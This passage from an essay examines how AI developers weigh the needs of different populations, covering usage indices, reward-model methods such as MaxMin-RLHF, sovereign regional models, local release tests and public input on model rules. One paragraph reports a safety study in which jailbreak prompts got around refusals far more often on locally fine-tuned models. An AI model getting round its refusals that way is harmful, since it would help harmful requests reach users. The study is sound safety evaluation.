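The project calls the discussions the most representative source of its kind, but it recruits participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and sessions last between 15 minutes and an hour, according to the *Global Dialogues* page. This leaves out people without reliable internet access and most people who have never heard of such sites. A phone survey can reach some of them. For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the United Nations Development Programme had interviewers call about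 1,000 people in most of the countries it covered. In some countries they dialled random numbers and used quotas for age, gender and education. Phone surveys miss people without phones, but participants don't need to have used AI.

### Do people ask for what they say they want?

Few studies have both interviews and logs from the same people. One is a small project in Pakistan, where schools teach nothing about menstruation and many families avoid the subject. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 30 women at a public college in a poor part of Lahore, then built a chatbot to suit them. The women wanted to write Urdu in the Latin alphabet, as they do with friends, and to use WhatsApp, which cheap phone packages cover. They also wanted medical experts to check the chatbot's information. Researchers could not have learned about the first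 two needs from the logs of an existing English-language app, because women who had those needs would not have been using it.

Thirteen women then used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages. As the workshops had suggested, they asked about taboos and about problems that their families dismissed as normal. A less expected finding from use and follow-up interviews was that some women thought of the chatbot as male or female, which affected how comfortable they felt asking intimate questions because of their beliefs about modesty. The chatbot also had trouble with local health beliefs. In this tiny sample, made up entirely of students, the workshops mostly showed how the women wanted to reach the service, and use showed how they felt about talking to it.

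A larger comparison comes from an earlier test of Anthropic's interviewer with 1,250 professionals (Anthropic, 2025). Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working through tasks with it) and 35% as automation. In Claude's logs, the shares were 47% and 49%. Anthropic lists five possible explanations for the difference. The professionals may differ from the users in the logs, they may use other products for other tasks, they may edit Claude's work after the conversation ends, their reports may not match what they do, or they may see their use as more collaborative than it looks.

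Counting could also explain it. The interviews counted people by their main way of working, while the logs counted conversations. Suppose 65% of people work through 60% of their tasks with AI, and the other 35% do so for 25% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of tasks, augmentation makes up

$$0.65\times0.60+0.35\times0.25\approx48\%$$

of all tasks, close to the figure in the logs, although everyone described their work correctly. The difference between 65% and 47% is therefore weak evidence that people misreport what they do.

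Stated hopes about learning differ more between regions than logged requests do. In interviews, South Asians were about 1.6 times as likely as Claude users worldwide to name learning as their main hope, but coursework's share of Claude use in India was only about 1.1 times its share worldwide. The two measures cover different things, since South Asia includes more than India and a programmer who wants to learn a new language isn't doing coursework. Still, a company that looked only at its logs could miss the greater interest in learning that the interviews suggest.

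Anthropic may soon be able to compare what people say they need with how they use Claude. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, its privacy terms allow it to combine people's answers with summaries of their Claude use. This could show, for instance, whether Nigerians who hope to start a business ask Claude for business advice.

### Has asking changed any assistants?

The clearest changes are in small local products. The Lahore workshops determined the chatbot's language, platform and sources, and its developers corrected it after seven of the women tried it for a week. After Jha and colleagues tested their system on the 781 questions, their partners began a pilot on the WhatsApp service that had collected those questions. In both cases the people asking communities what they needed were also building the tool, so they could act on the answers quickly.

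The effect on general assistants is much harder to trace. Anthropic writes that its interviews inform how it builds Claude, but its examples are further research, including a study of users' wellbeing, and work with non-profits. It doesn't name any change to Claude's training or behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project, which has an interest in showing that its work matters, says that Meta, Cohere and agencies of several governments have used its discussions. It also says that its model tests influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but not which models changed or how.

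Its tests with local groups are more specific. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, it and organisations there asked models practical questions for voters. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local context. Telling the model where the user lives would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

Samiksha has grown to more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages, with over 100,000 human ratings, and now covers farming, education and law as well as health. The Collective Intelligence Project and Karya are also testing models on Indian legal questions in a project with Anthropic, and plan to do the same for farming, including spoken questions. Through this work, Anthropic can learn directly about the needs of people who rarely appear in Claude's logs, though none of the partners has yet reported a change to Claude as a result.

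## Whose requests should count, and how could the targets change?

A company that trains on a random sample of its conversations weights each population by how much it uses the model, even if nobody at the company chose that rule. The company could instead weight populations by number of users, total size, or revenue, or give priority to the people its model serves worst. The rule also affects which users the company tries to give better answers to next.

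### How much does one person count?

Anthropic's usage index, which compares a country's share of Claude conversations with its share of working-age people, shows how much the rule matters. Appel and colleagues put the index at 4.57 for Singapore and 0.27 for India in August 2025. If conversations count equally, one working-age resident of Singapore therefore counts about 17 times as much as one of India:

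$$\frac{4.57}{0.27}\approx 17$$

Changing what is counted can also reverse the order of countries. The United States supplied 21.6% of the conversations and India 7.2%, so counting conversations gives the United States three times India's weight. Counting working-age people instead would give India about 4.5 times the weight of the United States.

The gap has lasted. Anthropic ranked India second in total Claude use in November 2025, but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. In March 2026, Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reported that India had an index of 0.28 and ranked 98th. These figures describe the mix of use, which may differ from the mix in Anthropic's training data. They also count conversations, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from more Singaporeans using Claude and how much from each of them using it more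 often.

An invented example shows how the rules can lead to different answers. In a richer country of 10 million people, 5 million use an assistant. Each user sends 24 messages a month and brings in $3. In a poorer country of 40 million people, 4 million use it, and each sends 10 messages and brings in 25 cents. The earlier request to balance a chemical equation makes up the same share of messages in both countries. Users in the richer country want to check a result, so the result alone is worth 1.0 to them and the full working 0.7. Users in the poorer country are students, for whom the result alone is worth 0.2 and the full working 0.9.

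| What the company counts | Richer country's weight | Result only | Full working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 94% | **0.95** | 0.71 |
| Messages | 75% | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Users | 56% | 0.64 | **0.79** |
| Population | 20% | 0.36 | **0.86** |
| The worst-served country only | – | 0.20 | **0.70** |

### The case for each rule

Counting messages reflects what users actually ask for, so the company doesn't have to guess what people who never use its product might want. Someone who asks 50 questions a week also has more to gain from good answers than someone who tried the assistant once. But past demand depends partly on past quality, so the count leaves out nurses who gave up on asking in Hausa because the answers were poor.

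Counting users instead of requests stops a few heavy users or automated scripts from dominating. OpenAI partly did this when it limited each customer to 200 requests in InstructGPT's training data. But a person who relies on an assistant every day then gets no more weight than one who opened it out of curiosity.

Companies have some reason to weight requests by revenue, although this is the easiest rule to dismiss. They have to answer to their customers, subscriptions help pay for free accounts, and a payment is better evidence than a click that someone values the product. But payments are poor evidence of how much people with different incomes value it, because the same subscription might cost an hour's wages in Denmark and several days' wages in Malawi.

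Money can also affect who gets attention when nobody has adopted a revenue rule. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found that the estimated GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on that language better than the number of speakers did. GDP and number of speakers are closely related, and the study covers academic papers from before ChatGPT, so it is only indirect evidence about today's assistants.

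Counting everyone in the population fits the most ambitious company goals. OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, which includes people who have never used ChatGPT. But a better assistant does little for them unless they start using it, so this rule partly assumes that they will. The rule also does little for small populations, since a language with 50,000 speakers would have almost no weight beside Hindi.

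Blasi and colleagues offer a way to adjust this. They give language $l$, with $n_l$ speakers, the weight

$$d_l=\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all languages. With $\tau=1$, a language with 100 million speakers counts 100 times as much as one with a million. With $\tau=0.5$ it counts ten times as much, and with $\tau=0$ they count equally. Multiplying each weight by how well technology works in that language, and adding the results, gives a single score for the whole world.

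In their 2021 data, improving performance in Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish would have raised this score most when speakers counted equally. A middle value of $\tau$ favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yorùbá, which have many speakers but poor language technology. When languages counted equally, the priorities included Warlpiri, an Aboriginal Australian language, and North Sami, spoken in northern Scandinavia. The models have changed greatly since, but a company using this formula today would still have to choose $\tau$ itself, because data can't determine which value is right.

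The remaining rule is to help whoever the model serves worst. According to *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of AI research on Indian languages, Choudhury and Deshpande drew on the philosopher John Rawls in 2021 to argue for choosing the multilingual model that scores highest in its worst language. The rule is appealing because people who didn't know which language they would be born into might well choose it.

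Taken strictly, however, the rule has absurd results. Raising the quality of answers for 1,000 people from 0.30 to 0.31 would count as better than raising it for a million people from 0.40 to 0.90. Measuring inequality alone doesn't help either. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to performance across Indian languages. The coefficient is 0 whenever performance is equal in every language, even if it is terrible in all of them.

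A more workable rule is to set a minimum for every group and then maximise the average. If the company in the table required its answers to be worth at least 0.6 to users in each country, it would show the full working however it counted users. The minimum protects small groups without letting any one of them determine the result, although the company would still have to decide which groups get a minimum.

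### What each remedy can change

Choosing weights changes nothing until the company changes its training, its product or its tests. The available remedies address different problems:

| Remedy | Which requests the model learns to serve | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing requests | Yes | No |
| Training for the worst-off group | No | Yes |
| Reward models for each country | No | Yes |
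| Asking about or remembering the user's situation | No | Yes |
| Regional models | If developers use local requests | If local people judge the answers |
| Local tests before release | If the questions come from local users | If local people judge the answers |
| Public input on written rules | Very little | Yes |

### Rebalancing requests

The simplest way to rebalance requests is to weight each one by its country's target share of requests divided by that country's actual share. If the target is the country's share of the working-age population, the weight is 1 divided by the usage index. A request from India would count 3.7 times, one from Nigeria five times and one from Singapore about 0.2 times.

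Large weights make the data less informative, because a few conversations have to stand for many. If $w_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$, the weighted data provides roughly as much information as this number of equally weighted conversations:

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 950 of 1,000 conversations come from one country and 50 from another, and the company wants the countries to count equally. Each of the 50 conversations then has to count ten times and each of the 950 about half, which reduces the effective sample size to 190. Any oddity in the 50, such as one person's long series of similar requests, also counts ten times.

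Reweighting also amplifies the requests of people who already use the product. Software makes up nearly half of India's Claude use, so giving every Indian conversation more weight would add many web development requests but very few from farmers or health workers. A company would have to collect those requests separately, as the Samiksha project did for health questions in Indian languages.

### Training for the worst-off group

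Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, changed the training goal so that the model improves its answers for whichever group is currently worst off. In simplified form, their goal is

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\min_u F_u(\pi)-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0)\Big]$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to model $\pi$'s answers. The second term is the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

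To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each judge to the model that best predicts that judge's choices. It then retrains each model on the judges assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During the main training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the assistant to raise that score.

This procedure doesn't use nationality, so two people in Lagos can end up in different groups, and a student in Lagos can share a group with one in Lima. This largely avoids the problem that countries aren't uniform, but the developer has to choose the number of groups in advance and needs several judgements from each person.

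Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model must leave some groups worse off than they could be. In their formula, the minimum loss grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but it only rules out serving every group perfectly and doesn't show that the loss is always large.

Their experiment with one reward model shows the problem clearly. They had GPT-4 play judges from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes:

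| Majority : minority | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model was right about the minority's preferences less often than the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to prefer the answers that the minority disliked. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, so a shared reward model can fail even a large minority.

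The researchers then used both methods to train Tülu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. With a single reward model and a 10:1 majority-to-minority split, the trained model's answers won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, averaged over the three pairs. With MaxMin-RLHF, both figures were about 57%, a gain of about 12 points for the minority with no loss for the majority.

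That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The description of the experiment suggests that MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size. A single reward model also trained on equal groups scored about 55% and 53%, which reduces MaxMin-RLHF's advantage to roughly two points for one group and four for the other. The test used only 50 requests and no human participants. GPT-4 both simulated the judges and scored the results.

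The tastes in a smaller test were also easy to reconcile, because one group wanted positive film reviews, the other wanted short ones, and a model can write reviews that are both. The chemistry request is harder. If the assistant can't tell users apart, the method's best policy is to show the full working 80% of the time and only the result 20% of the time, which is worth 0.76 on average to each group. That policy would stay the same even if students sent only one request in 1,000, so everyone else would get answers worth 0.76 when they could have had 1.0.

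The groups' scores are also hard to compare because a reward model learns only the differences in score between answers. Adding ten points to all its scores would change none of its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst off. A developer therefore needs a common scale to identify the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining models trained for different preferences, also says that MaxMin-RLHF has "notable practical limitations".

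### Reward models for each country

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each country. When Oh and colleagues did this in the ordinary way, average accuracy rose only modestly, to 62.1%. With their own method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, they try to pick out the judgements that make a country distinctive.

It starts with a general reward model and removes the comparisons in which that model already agrees with the country's judges. This leaves between a third and a half of the data. Each remaining comparison then gets the weight

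$$W=\min\!\left(e^{(r_+-r_-)/\beta},\,1\right)$$

where $r_+$ is the general model's score for the answer the judge preferred, $r_-$ is its score for the other answer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta=1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model puts the rejected answer one point ahead, and 0.05 if it puts it three points ahead. The new reward model therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements.

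The weighting is essential. When the researchers only removed the comparisons on which everyone agreed, accuracy fell to 46.9%, apparently because the model learned to contradict the general model. With both removal and weighting, plus some tuning, accuracy reached 63.4%, 1.3 points above ordinary training. Results were best for Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7% without tuning. On the newer and larger Tülu 3 reward model, the full method scored slightly below ordinary training (61.8% against 62.9%), and weighting alone beat ordinary training by less than 0.2 points. The method can reduce the amount of training data needed, but it does not reliably make reward models much more accurate.

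Its central assumption is also risky. Oh and colleagues reason that a judge who strongly contradicts the general model is more likely to be mistaken or to hold an extreme view. That is often true, and giving such judgements less weight helps keep hateful preferences out of the model. But strong disagreement can also reflect a local need that the general model doesn't capture. If Malawian students strongly prefer full working and the general model scores short answers much higher, this method gives the students' judgements the least weight.

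The researchers warn that national averages can hide minorities and encourage stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues at Meta found wide variation in values within all five countries they surveyed. Suppose 70% of a country's people want a religious reply when they write about a loss and 30% want a secular one. Training the assistant with a national reward model could make it give everyone the religious reply. This would suit more people than a secular default, but it would replace a foreign majority's preference with a local majority's, and secular users would be no better off. An assistant that assumes everyone in India is Hindu would make the same mistake with Muslims and Christians.

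Oh and colleagues also point out that someone could use such methods to tailor propaganda to a region. Their data is entirely in English, so it provides little evidence of what people in Mexico or Chile prefer when they write in Spanish.

### How far should an assistant adapt to one person?

An assistant can safely use a user's country to choose which emergency numbers and tax rules to give, since everyone in Bolivia, for example, needs the Bolivian ones whatever they believe. Country is a poor guide to whether a user wants a prayer, a blunt opinion or a hint instead of a solution, because these preferences depend on the person. The assistant can ask about them or remember what the user has said before. This serves people who differ from their neighbours better than any national setting does.

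Defaults still matter because many people never change them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI system should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". Asking people to choose between two answers can't capture that distinction. A developer could train on both kinds of preference, for example by teaching the assistant to give a neutral condolence by default and a religious one when the user mentions their faith.

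The same researchers describe an earlier proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a model to their liking but not override certain shared rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) takes this approach for ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products. Customisation, personalisation and localisation may change only the defaults, called "guidelines", unless the law requires changes to rules with higher authority. A user can therefore ask for religious language or a stricter tutor, but not for help with a weapon of mass destruction.

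These limits address the objection that some standards should hold everywhere, at least for severe harms. A shared standard of honesty is harder to apply, because people who agree on a rule against false statements still disagree about what truthfulness means.

### Do regional models know their region better?

Governments and companies in many countries have used local data to build "sovereign" models, which they promise will reflect local language and culture. These models could in principle correct both the mix of requests and the answers, since a Thai company, for example, can collect Thai requests and hire Thai judges.

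*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

| Questions | Regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
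| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.0% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

The comparison is unfair to the Thai and Nordic models, which are small and cheap to run. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the Meta model both were built on. It scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian, slightly higher than the local versions, so local training did not add the kind of knowledge these questions test. The Korean result is more encouraging for regional models. HyperClovaX scored at least 14 points higher than the large French and Chinese models, although it scored lower than GPT-4o.

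A very small group of fifteen native speakers also rated longer answers from 1 to 5. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency and the original Llama 1.0. In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored 1.3 and Llama 2.6, so local training seems to have made the answers worse. A regional model can therefore be valuable where the alternative barely writes the language, but a local model is not guaranteed to be better. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none comes from Africa or South Asia.

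Local training can also weaken safety. Chae and colleagues combined each of ten harmful requests with 75 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. These attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time on the original Llama and about two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic versions. A developer who adapts a model to a region therefore has to retest its refusals, including in the local language.

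Instead of building a separate model, developers can adapt an existing one. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT for students to the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is close to what the Malawian chemistry student needs, though Estonia is a rich country and OpenAI reports no results yet.

### When "local values" means the government's values

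Governments have an interest in how sovereign models describe them. Chae and colleagues define these models partly by their close ties to national AI plans or public funding. A ministry that pays for a model, or permits it to operate, may ask for changes that protect the ministry from criticism and justify them as reflecting local culture.

A company can't rely on local law alone to decide what it should accept. India's ban on revealing the sex of a fetus protects girls, and a maternal health chatbot should follow it. But another country's law might forbid any mention of a massacre by its army, and a company that simply obeys local law would follow that one too.

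In its own products, OpenAI lets localisation affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The company also rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance in every deployment.

These are useful protections. A person in Bolivia and one in Spain should get different emergency numbers but the same account of an election, and OpenAI's rule permits this. Readers who see a notice also know to look elsewhere, though the answer still omits the facts. But the commitments on facts and notices cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A government that built its own service on OpenAI's model would have to respect the ban on persecution, but these commitments wouldn't oblige it to tell citizens what it had removed.

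A company can check a government's account of local values by asking the public directly. But people may not speak freely, and a majority may support censoring a minority, so the company also needs some limits that neither a government nor a local survey can remove.

### Local tests before release

A company could also refuse to release a model that does worse than its predecessor on any of a set of local tests. An average score would not reveal such failures. Suppose English makes up 95% of use and Hausa 1%, and a new model scores two points higher in English but 20 points lower in Hausa. If nothing else changes, the usage-weighted average still rises by 1.7 points. Requiring the new model to at least match the old one in Hausa would block the release until the company fixed the problem.

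Such a rule needs large tests. If a company runs 20 independent local tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that is no worse anywhere would still fail at least one of them 64% of the time:

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Less sensitive tests would raise fewer false alarms, but they would also miss real failures. Chance could easily produce a five-point drop with 200 questions per model, but it rarely would with 2,000. Asking the old and new models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, and people can retest a failed language before the company decides.

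The tests also have to reflect what local people ask and how they judge the answers. GPT-4o's scores barely matched those of Samiksha's human raters, so a company should have local people do the judging. It should also recruit raters from more than one local group and report each group's scores separately. Otherwise a model that serves only a country's majority well can still pass.

A release condition can improve a model only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to collect the missing requests or hire better judges.

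### Who gets to change the written rules?

OpenAI has tried asking the public about its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and South Africa. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices, in their own language if they wished.

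OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't practical.

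This connects public opinion to a company's rules more directly than most surveys do. But the 80% figure is weaker evidence of approval than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it might agree with people even where the Spec's wording does not. OpenAI also chose the requests, and it didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

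The weighting problem arises here too. About a third of participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI also focused on preferences shared across the whole group, which is sensible for a single set of rules but leaves out cases where countries, or groups within them, want different things. Because the requests were about contested values, the exercise could not show whether a model explains chemistry badly or lacks current maize prices.

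The participants judged each answer on its own, without considering the effect of millions of people receiving similar ones. OpenAI gives this as a reason for not simply adopting the most popular view, with mass political persuasion as an example. The reason is fair because a person may enjoy a persuasive political message and still not want a company to send such messages to a whole country. But if OpenAI doesn't simply adopt the most popular view, the company has the final say.

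OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input, and it has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults reflecting different values. That could help people who are poorly served by a single compromise. The company would still have to decide which groups get their own defaults and which set a new user starts with. If it assigned defaults by country, the secular user in a religious country would again have to know that another setting existed.
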